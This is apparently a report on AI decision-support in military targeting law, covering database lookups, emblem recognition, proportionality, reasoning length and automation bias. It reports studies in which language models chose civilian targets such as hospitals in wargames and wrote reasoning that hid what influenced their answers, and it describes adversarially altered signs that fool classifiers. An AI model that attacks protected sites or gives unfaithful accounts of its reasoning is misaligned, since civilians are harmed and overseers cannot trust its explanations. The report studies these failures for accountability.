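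Some of the parts can overlap. For example, the lawyer and the model can both start on the target file as soon as it arrives. If the lawyer needs two minutes to read it, 100 seconds of machine reasoning may add nothing to the total delay, and the lawyer will have formed an independent view before seeing the model's answer.

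## Which legal questions can be answered reliably in seconds?

Software can reliably answer a legal question in seconds if someone has already recorded the answer or a good image plainly shows it, but not if people still have to find out the facts. It can also assess in seconds whether a strike would cause excessive harm, but there is no agreed correct answer to check that assessment against.

A single strike usually raises several kinds of legal question. Checking whether a site is on the no-strike list requires a lookup. Spotting a red cross on the roof requires visual recognition, and finding out who is currently in the building requires up-to-date information. Deciding whether the expected civilian harm is excessive requires weighing it against the military advantage.

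### Lookups

A computer can compare a pair of coordinates with a list of protected sites almost instantly, without lapses from fatigue or forgetfulness. Attacks on hospitals in Yemen give a good reason to automate this check. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) report in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* that most of the Saudi-led coalition's attacks on hospitals there happened in dynamic targeting, and that the hospitals were on the no-strike list. They suspect that the usual way of consulting the list doesn't suit strikes at short notice.

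Questions about who may approve a strike can also be lookups. Huntley describes the film *Eye in the Sky*, in which a commander wants to strike two suicide bombers in a house while a young girl is just outside. The commander's lawyer answers that someone more senior must approve a strike likely to cause this much collateral damage. Once the staff have estimated the damage, software can give that answer by comparing the estimate with a threshold.

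Even a fast lookup gives a wrong answer if the record is outdated. In 2013 the school in Minab and the military base beside it were still one compound, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate school entrance. The Pentagon's old target database and the AI-powered platform that will replace it both supplied outdated intelligence for the strikes, while an analyst's note about the school was stored in another tool.

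A database becomes outdated even if few sites change each year. If 2% of sites changed use each year and nobody updated the database, about 18% of its entries would be wrong after ten years. A useful lookup therefore has to show when somebody last checked the entry. It also has to distinguish "not protected" from "no record", because a clinic that opened last week will produce no match.

Somebody also has to be responsible for noticing old entries. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to do this. But according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Palantir denied that it had to answer for the data in the system or spot flaws in the intelligence, and said nothing showed that its software had caused the error. An internal US report also blamed human error rather than the technology. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* questions whether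 investigators can separate the two, since the software affects how people handle intelligence. That doubt seems justified, because staff who expect a program to catch old records have less reason to look for them.

### Recognising emblems and surrender

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal are simple shapes that armies have agreed to respect, and they should be among the easier things for software to recognise. Devitt and colleagues ran a standard object-detection program on video of a mobile military hospital, and it marked the tents and trucks, then the red crosses on them. In separate trials, a detector picked out a person with a white flag, another with hands behind the head, and two people with their hands up, away from a rifle. These are selected examples without error rates, so they show that recognition is possible but not how often it fails.

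Poor images often make it hard to recognise a protective emblem. Dust, cloud or darkness can hide it, and a coloured marking may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared sensor, which detects heat. In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) estimate that signs such as a painted cross can be recognised from about 100 metres, although they call their figures rough estimates and expect optical sensors in general to work over kilometres. A missile flying at 250 metres a second covers 100 metres in 0.4 seconds. Unless its camera can recognise the cross from much farther away, somebody has to find it in an earlier image.

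Hinck and colleagues propose an emblem that transmits a radar signal. An approaching weapon would use the signal from a hospital to work out the hospital's position, then look up that position in a database of protected sites. It would then send a radio query to a tag at the hospital and break off the attack if the tag replied.

The hospital's signal would work through smoke and at a distance, but every weapon would need the right sensors and a connection to the database. An enemy could also jam the signal. And because it would stop weapons automatically, armies would have more reason to misuse it than a painted cross. Hinck and colleagues suggest digital certificates that a neutral body such as the Red Cross could revoke, but they report no tests of this design.

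Surrender is harder to recognise because a person's status can change within seconds. Devitt and colleagues suggest tracking the sequence in which somebody holds a gun, drops it and raises their hands, because a single frame might show only the gun. Wounded soldiers are even harder to recognise, since they rarely wear any sign of being wounded. Hinck and colleagues would use drone videos from the internet to train software to recognise their posture. But they also show drone images of soldiers in hiding, who remain lawful targets, and a man lying still in a ditch could be wounded or waiting in ambush.

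Test results can mislead if the categories don't match the legal question. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tests whether publicly available models can find people and vehicles in military scenes. It puts cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into one "vehicle" class to evaluate models trained on civilian images. The grouping is reasonable for that purpose, but a model could get a perfect score without distinguishing a bus from a tank.

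### Weapons that can only refuse

The philosopher Jai Galliott and the engineer Jason Scholz, in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), propose weapons that abort an attack when they recognise protected symbols, protected places or signs of surrender. People would still choose every target. Galliott and Scholz call this "minimally-just" AI and contrast it with Arkin's ethical governor, which has to assess everything that is permitted, including proportionality.

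The weapon would respond only to a protected object that nobody expected. If the staff already knew about a red cross at the site and had addressed it in their legal review, the weapon would continue. So it would guard against mistakes but not against a deliberate decision to attack a hospital. It would also keep a log for later review.

Devitt, Scholz and colleagues call the idea a safety net. If the software misses an emblem, the strike goes ahead as it would have without the software, but if it wrongly detects one, it aborts a lawful strike. Suppose a force attacks 1,000 targets, two of which are hospitals that everyone has missed, and the software wrongly detects an emblem at 1% of the others. It would abort about ten lawful strikes to save at most two hospitals. That is a good trade if the ten targets are warehouses that the force can attack again the next day, but less so if one is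 a launcher about to fire on a town.

The safety-net argument also assumes that people keep checking as carefully as before. Suppose the staff catch 90% of mistakenly targeted hospitals, and the weapon catches 80% of the rest. Then 2% get through, compared with 10% without the weapon's check. But if the staff relax and catch only half, 10% get through, the same as without the software. The expectation that Maven would catch old intelligence suggests this is a real danger.

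Enemies might try to fool such a weapon. They could paint a red cross on an ammunition store, which is illegal, but Galliott and Scholz think checking marked sites with the Red Cross would expose many fakes. A subtler trick is to alter a sign so that people still recognise it but software doesn't. In one experiment, researchers altered stop signs so that a program classified every one as a speed-limit sign. Another team found that programs which first locate the sign in the scene identified the altered signs correctly every time. Galliott and Scholz find this reassuring, though they ask for more research. The evidence is also old and concerns road signs, so an army would need to repeat the tests with its own sensors.

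The proposal might have helped the hospitals in Yemen, which displayed a red crescent and had reported their locations. It would probably not have helped the school in Minab, because schools don't carry the emblem and a weapon that relied on stored locations would have needed a correct entry for the school.

Nobody outside the US military can say how well its current software recognises emblems, and the military may not know either. Just Security reported in 2026 that the Pentagon has no specific requirement for targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. It also reported that test procedures omit the emblems, which "appear" to be missing from the training data or treated as background. Much of this material is secret, so "appear" is an important qualification. Even if an undisclosed test exists, the gap in the requirements would remain.

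Just Security proposes a pass/fail test in which the software must not recommend a strike when a protective emblem, such as the red cross, is present. It also proposes that commanders confirm that each system can handle the aid organisations in its area. Many of these use their own logos, which software that passed a test on red crosses might still fail to recognise. Their work can also look military, because they travel in convoys, drive armoured vehicles and keep supplies in guarded compounds. In April 2024 Israeli forces struck a visibly marked convoy of the aid group World Central Kitchen in Gaza.

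### Fresh information

Software can count the people in a courtyard within seconds if a drone is already filming them in daylight. If the drone is elsewhere, or the people are indoors, a faster program makes little difference. Finding out how many people sleep in a house may require watching the door all evening.

Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of over 2,000 incidents in which civilians were killed or injured. In the vast majority, people had either missed signs that civilians were there or mistaken civilians for fighters. In some others, commanders had decided that the military value outweighed the harm.

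A fast answer is fairly safe if it states what the camera covered and when, such as "two adults in the courtyard at 14:02, interior not visible". Shortening it to "two people present" is dangerous because it omits that the interior was not visible, so the next reader has no reason to ask whether a family is inside. Even the full answer may be out of date two minutes later.

Language models add another risk. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that some errors are unavoidable because these models work by statistical inference, and that they can present false information confidently. If nobody has looked inside a building, the correct answer to "who is in there?" is "unknown", and a model that produces a plausible number instead makes the review worse, however quickly it answers.

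### Can software judge proportionality?

Critics of decision-support software have a strong argument that it cannot judge proportionality. The law requires a commander to judge the particular attack, whereas a trained model applies patterns from earlier cases. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026) warns that generalised machine decisions may undermine this case-by-case judgement.

Suppose a model has learned from past strikes that commanders usually accept up to three expected civilian deaths to destroy a missile launcher. The launcher now being targeted has run out of missiles, and a ceasefire begins in an hour. If the model has no data on either fact, it may still approve the strike. The past decisions may also have been unlawful, so consistency with them does not show that a new strike is lawful.

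Part of the objection would remain even with more data. There is no common unit for comparing a child's life with a launcher, so somebody has to make a moral choice, and a program can't value a life. The law assigns that choice to a commander, who has to answer for it and, unlike a program, can stand trial.

Statman and colleagues found that human experts also disagree widely. This weakens any claim that people reliably find the right answer, but it also means there is no agreed set of right answers for training a model or measuring its accuracy.

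Software can inform the proportionality judgement without making it. It can compare the likely damage from two bombs, or show how the estimate changes if the force waits until dark. If there is a 20% chance that a family of five is at home, and the bomb would kill all of them, the software can calculate that the expected number of deaths is one. Someone still has to find out whether 20% is right and decide whether the target justifies the risk.

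In practice, it is difficult to separate informing a decision from making it. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* argues that when software flags behaviour as suspicious, it "does more than inform human decision-making; it shapes it". A commander who sees "expected deaths: 1" in green may stop asking about the 20%. This is a good reason to show the assumptions beside the number and to leave out any verdict of "proportionate". It is a weaker reason to withhold the estimate, because commanders would then have to guess, and their guesses would also shape the decision.

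Some proportionality judgements are easy once the facts are known. If reliable surveillance shows nobody within several kilometres of a tank in the desert, proportionality can be judged in seconds. A strike that would kill a hundred people in a shelter along with one sentry can be rejected just as quickly. The hard part of a fast check is recognising which cases are this clear. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues describe a method, still in development, for scoring the legal and ethical difficulty of a mission in advance.

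### A car driving miles from friendly troops

*The New York Times* reported that the US definition of hostile intent could sometimes cover even a car driving miles from friendly troops. Huntley's reply shows that a single judgment can depend on more than one of these questions. He would want to know several things about the car and the people in it before treating it as a threat. He doesn't say how long it would take to find out. The last column of the table below assumes that the staff have a good database and a live video feed.

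| What the lawyer would ask | Could software answer in five seconds? |
|---|---|
| Has anyone intercepted a conversation showing that the occupants are fighters on their way to attack? | Yes, if someone has translated it and linked it to this car |
| Did the car leave a known bomb factory? | Yes, if a drone has followed it from the start |
| Has it carried fighters or supplies to or from the front? | Yes, if earlier sightings are linked to this car |
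| Are the occupants doing something that preceded past attacks? | It could find a resemblance, but not establish what they intend |
| Is further intelligence available? | Only if someone has already collected it |
| What actions is the commander or operator relying on? | No, a person has to explain |

Three of the six answers could be looked up quickly, but only if people had already done the translating, tracking and linking. An empty result would prove very little, because it could mean either that the car has no connection with the enemy or that nobody has watched it before.

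Even with several positive answers, a judgement would still be needed. The rules-of-engagement handbook that Huntley quotes requires a reasonable belief that an attack is imminent, based on all the facts known at the time. A car that carried supplies for fighters last month may be carrying vegetables today. An intercepted call in which the driver says he is about to attack a US position would be far stronger evidence.

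The question about past attacks is probably the most dangerous one to answer by matching patterns, because a car can resemble earlier car bombs without carrying explosives. In November 2023 an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and three granddaughters in a car in southern Lebanon after the family had loaded jugs of water into it. Just Security compares this with the 2021 strike in Kabul, where observers also mistook water jugs for explosives. It suggests that algorithms trained on old footage of car bombs may have flagged both cars, but says this is impossible to know.

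The staff may also have more than five seconds. Even if a car three miles away is heading straight for a US position at 30 miles an hour, it will take six minutes to arrive. The staff could use that time to keep watching, question the operator or warn the driver.

### Are manifestly unlawful orders the easy case?

A manifestly unlawful order is ideal for a fast check when the order itself contains the facts that make it illegal. "Shoot the prisoners", for example, states both the act and the status of the victims, and any useful check must recognise it as a crime.

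The claim fails when the order leaves those facts out. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* found that guided weapons hit the school in Minab and 12 other structures in the adjacent Revolutionary Guards compound. The orders are not public, but if they listed 13 sets of coordinates and described all of them as military buildings, nothing in the list would look illegal. Anyone could have seen the problem if one line had read "girls' primary school, during lessons".

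A check for manifest illegality could therefore approve the list and be correct by its own standard, even though the attack was unlawful. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) identifies the breach as the failure to take all feasible precautions. Software that read only the order could not have detected that the building was a school, though the people who approved the target could have found out.

An officer who wants to hide a crime can exploit the same weakness by changing "shoot the prisoners" to "engage the four men at this location". A check of the wording alone will flag the first order but miss the second, even though the men are prisoners in both cases.

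A fast check can also flag a lawful attack as unlawful. An order to "destroy the school" sounds manifestly unlawful, but the building may have been empty of pupils for months while enemy troops fired rockets from it. The attack might then be lawful, depending on who else is nearby and how the force carries it out.

The check would work better if every order had to state what is at the location, who is there, how the staff know and when they last looked. Software can spot a blank field in less than a second. It could answer "cannot tell" to the order about the four men, since nobody has said who they are. But if the officer enters "enemy fighters", somebody has to look at the men to confirm it.

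## Does longer reasoning make a model's legal judgement better?

Letting a language model reason before it answers usually improves its legal judgement, sometimes by a lot. But the gains tend to shrink as the reasoning gets longer, and on some tasks accuracy falls. No public study seems to have measured how accuracy on targeting law changes with reasoning time, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

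A model generates each token from the preceding text, including what it has already written. If it has to answer immediately, it must settle every part of the question at once. With extended reasoning, it can first work out whether the truck is a military objective, then who is in the courtyard, then whether a smaller weapon would be enough, using each result in the next step. It can also identify exceptions and correct earlier mistakes.

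*Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) shows that as logic problems got bigger, a model that had to answer directly soon did no better than chance, while a reasoning model stayed almost perfect. Targeting law has a similar structure to these problems, because a strike is lawful only if several conditions all hold, and an exception can reverse one of them.

### Legal tasks with reasoning off and on

The largest gain on a legal task comes from American trade secret law. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, gave models pairs of cases, each described by four facts, such as a company having revealed its secret in public. The models had to find differences that could justify a different outcome. The three tasks increased in difficulty and had 253 questions each, and a program calculated the correct answers from formal rules.

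Researchers compared two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, one with reasoning and one without. Both listed the differences between two cases perfectly. When asked whether a lawyer could emphasise a given difference and whether the other side could play it down, the reasoning version got 79% right and the other 30%, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing two yes-or-no answers. When asked to list every difference that mattered, the reasoning version scored 34% and the other zero.

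Reasoning took an average of 9,596 tokens on the second task and 15,678 on the third. At the 80 tokens a second assumed earlier for a hosted model, the second task would take two minutes and the third more than three. But GPT-5 got 92% on the second task with only 3,189 tokens, or about 40 seconds, so using a better model can save more time than shortening the reasoning limit on a weaker one.

*BenGER* (2026) tested the same two versions of Qwen3 on German law, and the reasoning version did only slightly better, by 3.5 points on one set of questions and 4.1 on another. The best models were about 28 points ahead of the reasoning version on the first set. The gains may be small because German legal method requires the writer to apply each element of a rule to the facts in turn, so a model without extended reasoning works through many of the same steps in its answer.

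Reasoning can also hurt performance when the task is only to find relevant text. In *ContractEval* (2025), models had to pick out the clauses in commercial contracts that created a given legal risk. With reasoning on, several Qwen3 models scored lower on F1, which penalises both missed clauses and wrongly included ones. The extra reasoning may have led them to include irrelevant clauses. But *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that reasoning usually helped models judge which of several legal answers was better.

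Few of these studies report how long the models took. One that compares running times, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), asked models to predict how individual people would answer survey questions. Reasoning made the models between three and 21 times slower and changed their accuracy by at most two percentage points. Predicting survey answers is very different from legal judgement, but the result shows that longer reasoning can improve accuracy very little.

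### The law of armed conflict

In *WARBENCH*, the closest study to a targeting review, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned 136 real conflicts since 1945 into anonymised scenarios. They asked nine models, acting as tactical commanders, to recommend a course of action. The scenarios included human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. Military law experts wrote checklists for grading the answers, and three language models applied them.

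Five of the nine models could run with reasoning off or on. The compliance score below is the share of legal constraints that a model's recommendations complied with. The last column is calculated from the two scores.

| Model | Compliance, reasoning off | Compliance, reasoning on | Share of violations removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 94.5% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 91.5% | 26% |
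| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 89.1% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 84.5% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 42.4% | 6% |

Although the average gain was only 3.8 points, the four large models committed about a quarter to a third fewer violations. The small model, the only one of the five that a unit could easily carry into the field, still broke the law more often than it complied. Li and colleagues read samples of the reasoning and found that it mainly made models more likely to bring up a legal constraint, for example by checking whether a target was a protected site, and did much less to improve their tactics.

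The study compares only reasoning off with reasoning on, so it can't show whether 30 seconds would have worked as well as three minutes. It gives times in seconds only for small models in their standard mode. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen took 31 seconds per decision on a gaming laptop. Compressing it to save memory cut the time to 20 seconds, but its compliance fell from 38.5% to 14.5%. The results also call for caution because all three models that graded the answers were among the nine tested.

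A side experiment in the same study is closer to a legality check, because the models judged somebody else's plan. On 27 scenarios, five models agreed with human experts 71% of the time when they used their own legal judgement and 89% when they followed the experts' checklist. The checklist also reduced the share of lawful decisions they wrongly condemned from 20% to 6%. The sample is tiny, but a good list of questions may help more than extra minutes of reasoning. Li and colleagues also suggest telling a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything. That would take seconds, but they did not test it separately.

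Models seem to need little reasoning to recite the rules. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. They did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, because they thought a suitable model should know the rule without help. The best models got 95.4% right. But in one published question, about a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, the model only has to identify which constraint applies. The correct option restates the proportionality rule, so the model can answer without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

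Models also recognise many openly illegal requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test in which eight models received 322 requests for help violating the law of armed conflict, such as advice on attacking civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests.

### Applying written policies

Companies use language models to check whether messages break their written policies, which resembles checking a strike against the rules of engagement. Both sets of rules can change from one day to the next, so a model has to apply the current text rather than what it learned in training.

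*LPG* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-4B on such policies. Reasoning raised its accuracy only from 75.6% to 77.3%, but doubled its F1 score for catching violations, from 27% to 55%. When most messages are harmless, a model that approves nearly everything will usually be right, so a large improvement in catching violations can have little effect on accuracy. The same would be true of strikes if most proposals were lawful.

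The researchers then removed only the rule that a message had broken, which changed the right answer from "violation" to "safe". The model changed its answer in 64% of cases without reasoning and in 82% with reasoning. A model trained to check policies had the highest accuracy on the original test, at 81.7%, but changed its answer only 36% of the time. It had apparently learned what violations usually look like and relied less on the rules it was given. A commander who had just changed the rules of engagement would want to know that before relying on the model's accuracy score.

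Shuffling the order of the rules lowered the model's accuracy by almost three points without reasoning and made almost no difference with it. *DynaGuard* (2025) found that Qwen3 became less accurate as policies grew from one rule to more than 40. Sending the model only the rules that apply to the mission could therefore make the check more accurate and faster, provided somebody picks the right rules.

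### When more reasoning adds little or does harm

Models have little room to improve on easy questions. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), models used 15 to 20 times as much computing as ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points from 94.4% on easy tasks and by 9 points from 8.4% on hard ones, so the models still failed more than four-fifths of the hard tasks.

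Reasoning can also make some correct judgements wrong. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared judgements of the same answers with reasoning on and off. In the category that required the most reasoning, 16.6% of the judgements were correct only with reasoning on, and 1.7% were correct only with it off. This is a net gain, but an army would still want to know which cases made up the 1.7%.

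The best-known evidence that longer reasoning can make a model less accurate comes from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). One type of question in the paper says that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asks how many fruits you have. In one set-up, the researchers varied the limit on each model's reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right without extended reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on the questions with probabilities and to around 80% on those with code.

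In another set-up, each model answered every question five times, choosing its own length each time. The researchers then ranked the five answers from shortest to longest. When a question contained five distractions, DeepSeek R1 got about 70% of its shortest answers right but only 30% of its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less with length. The models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant material, apparently trying to use everything in the question.

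Gema and colleagues also asked models to predict students' grades, and some gave more weight to misleading details the longer they reasoned. Giving the models a few worked examples largely corrected this. Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, so the harm depends on the kind of question.

A target file contains plenty that could distract a model in this way, such as old sightings, sensor readings and probabilities about other buildings. Extra details similarly misled the analysts who watched the Toyota in Kabul. Gema and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to distract. But according to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a comparison of AI agents published this year still found that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most of its runs.

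Other evidence for "overthinking" is weaker. In the trade secret study, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens when it got the second task wrong and 3,081 when it got it right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models get stuck in unproductive loops. But *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that models reason for longer on harder problems, which they would get wrong more often anyway, so the longer reasoning may not be causing the errors. The evidence from the fruit questions avoids this problem because it compares long and short answers to the same question.

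Unusually long reasoning could still be a useful warning. If checks normally take 2,000 tokens and one reaches 8,000, the case is probably hard, and a lawyer should look at it.

### Reasons that do not match the verdict

The reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its answer, so a lawyer may not be able to catch the model's mistakes by reading it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned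 it, so length is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

Suppose a target file is marked "priority, commander's intent", and the model approves the strike with three paragraphs on military advantage. The lawyer can usefully check whether those paragraphs are right, but can't tell from them whether the model would have refused the same strike without the label. To find out, someone has to remove the label and run the check again, much as the policy researchers deleted a rule to see whether the answer changed. This testing is best done before the model is in use, because each extra run takes as long as the first.

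### "Red Lines and Grey Zones"

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) is a benchmark that examines which targets language models choose when they run a war themselves. It simulated an air conflict between six unnamed countries, all controlled by copies of the same model. Each simulation lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each country could choose up to three of 30 actions, which ranged from sending messages to launching air strikes.

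Fifteen of the actions were strikes. Five hit military targets such as an airbase, and five hit "dual-use" targets such as a bridge or a power station, which may be lawful depending on the facts. The other five hit civilian targets, including a refugee camp and a hospital. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models, split equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

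He counted civilian and dual-use strikes and gave each kind of strike an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three historical attacks. Striking a bridge counted as five deaths and striking a hospital as 210.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.8 |
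| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.4 |

Six countries can take up to 252 actions over 14 turns, at three actions each per turn, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets in only about one action in 70. But the menu described these targets plainly, and nobody needed more intelligence to see that bombing a refugee camp was wrong. The models attacked civilians at similar rates across regions.

Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. This rise is not evidence about the effect of longer reasoning, since later turns came after more fighting. Drinkall asked every model to explain its thinking but used the same instructions throughout and did not vary the reasoning time. He also warns that a menu in which half the options are strikes may have encouraged violence, and that the death figures are useful only for comparing models.

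Nobody seems to have repeated the benchmark on newer models. Li and colleagues tested models from early 2026, but their scenarios and scores differ too much from Drinkall's to show whether models have improved. Both studies also asked models to choose a course of action. A model that sometimes picks a hospital as a target when playing a general might still object to the same strike when asked to review it, and neither study shows whether it would.

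### The experiment nobody has published

The missing experiment would not be very difficult to run. Military lawyers would write several hundred strike files and agree on the correct answers in advance. They would separately score the files they disagreed on, probably including many of the proportionality cases. Each model would then review every file with reasoning off and with reasoning limited to, for example, 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens.

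The researchers would record how many seconds the model took to finish its answer after receiving the file, both in a data centre and on a field computer. They would count unlawful strikes that the model approved separately from lawful ones that it refused, since a model could improve one figure by making the other worse. Some files would lack a decisive fact, so the right answer would be "cannot tell". Others would contain distracting details or a recently changed rule of engagement.

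*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) offers a method for part of this. It compares five families of models on moral questions, switching reasoning on and off within the same model. This avoids a weakness of the trade secret study, whose two versions of Qwen3 had different training. The paper also warns that one company's "medium" setting may involve much more computation than another's, so researchers should measure the tokens and seconds themselves.

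If the true error rate fell from 20% to 12%, researchers would need about 330 files at each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall from 12% to 11%, they would need about 16,000. Using the same files at every setting would reduce these numbers, but showing that the first minute of reasoning helps would still be much easier than showing whether the second does.

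### Reasoning cannot supply missing facts

Longer reasoning can only help a model make better use of what is in the file. Suppose 100 walled compounds have identical files describing a military site, but five of them contain a school that nobody has recorded. The model has no basis for treating those five differently. It could approve all 100 strikes, including the five on schools, or avoid those five by refusing all 100. A recent photograph of each compound might show which ones contain schools, but more reasoning about the same files would not.

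A model also has trouble reasoning its way to facts it did not learn in training. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. For most of them, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy improved at first and then levelled off.

Reasoning can help a model detect missing information. If the only image of a compound is ten years old, a careful reviewer should point that out and ask for a new one. Models don't reliably do this. Li and colleagues deleted parts of their scenarios and scored the tactical quality of the recommendations on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40% of the information was missing, and to 0.52 when 60% was. With so little information, models often did not become more cautious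 or ask questions. For instance, when the scenario no longer mentioned nearby civilians but still gave troop numbers, they frequently just compared the troop numbers.

Conflicting reports hurt performance more. When 40% of the details were contradictory, the same model scored 0.48, and models tended to pick one version and ignore the other. These scores measure tactics rather than legality, but a legality check that chose between "barracks" and "school" without flagging the conflict would be dangerous.

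### When should the model stop?

A model should continue reasoning while the harm it can expect to avoid in the next second is greater than the harm that the delay can be expected to cause:

*fall in the error rate per second × average harm of an error > expected cost of delay per second*

These figures are invented to illustrate the rule. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time if it answers immediately, 12% after a minute of reasoning and 11% after two. An average error leads to ten deaths, either because an unlawful strike goes ahead or because a lawful strike that would have saved people does not. The first minute of reasoning prevents 0.8 expected deaths (0.08 × 10), or about 0.013 per second. The second minute prevents 0.1, or about 0.0017 per second.

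| Invented situation | Expected deaths per second of delay | First minute of reasoning | Second minute of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truck is parked for the night | Almost none | Worth it | Worth it |
| A launcher has a 3% chance each minute of firing and killing ten people | 0.005 | Worth it | Not worth it |
| The same launcher has a 20% chance each minute | 0.033 | Not worth it | Not worth it |

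Civilian software already uses similar comparisons. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes a system that predicts how much extra computing will help with each question and weighs that against the cost and the delay. The system did better than one that gave every question the same amount of computing, though its predictions were far from perfect. A military version would be harder to build because nobody has measured models' error rates on targeting law.

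A model should apply the rule to the whole of its next step, because halfway through checking an exception it may gain nothing in the next second and a lot in the next ten. The harm from delay can also increase suddenly. *e1* (2025) gives the example of a model that improves on a mathematics test but submits every answer after time is up, which makes it less useful than one that guesses. The same is true of a legality check that outlasts the decision window.

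The table is also simpler than most real decisions because it counts lives on both sides. If waiting would only let a supply truck escape, the commander has to judge how much that matters without a formula. Deciding to stop reasoning also doesn't make a strike lawful. In the third situation, the model gives its immediate answer, which is wrong one time in five, and the commander may still have to hold fire.

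The second minute may also have a better use. If a drone could look at the courtyard again in that time and cut the errors from 12% to 6%, that would avoid six times as much harm as another minute of reasoning.

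## How does the demand for speed change the review itself?

A demand for speed can weaken a legal review without anyone deciding to weaken it. People in a hurry rely more on a machine's suggestions. Commanders can use the time that software saves to approve more strikes, and staff have a reason to choose the label for a strike that requires the fewest checks. An institution that values speed highly may also lose the people whose job is to raise doubts. Experiments support the claim about machine suggestions fairly well, but the evidence for the other changes is mostly circumstantial.

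### Accepting the machine's answer

Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it. According to GZERO Media, he ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is gradually being lost without much notice. Her story doesn't show how common the habit is, or whether the targets he accepted were wrong. Accepting a possible target is also an earlier step than approving a strike.

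Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. In a legality check, it could lead a lawyer to overlook a school because the software raised no alert, or to accept a verdict of "lawful" despite evidence against it.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested whether time pressure makes this worse. Volunteers prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by applying written rules to their symptoms. Some saw an AI recommendation before they decided, some saw it only after giving a first answer, and others got no help or a mixture. In an experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure relied too heavily on advice they saw before deciding, and answered faster with it. The researchers did not see this pattern among people without time pressure.

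An earlier experiment with 159 people, in which researchers switched a timer on and off every five minutes, had mixed results. People changed their behaviour when they first came under pressure, but mostly kept the new behaviour after the timer was removed. If targeting staff do the same, habits formed on a frantic first day of war could last into quieter weeks.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, also found that people relied more on AI advice under time pressure, though only slightly. Its 28 participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, where 0 roughly means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. Relying more on advice isn't always a mistake, since a doctor who follows a more accurate program may make fewer errors. The alien experiment by Swaroop and colleagues is more worrying because it looked at agreement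 with wrong advice.

Time pressure can make people rely on the machine more or less. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study in which the effect depended on the task and on when the pressure began. People under stress can also reject correct output from a machine. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

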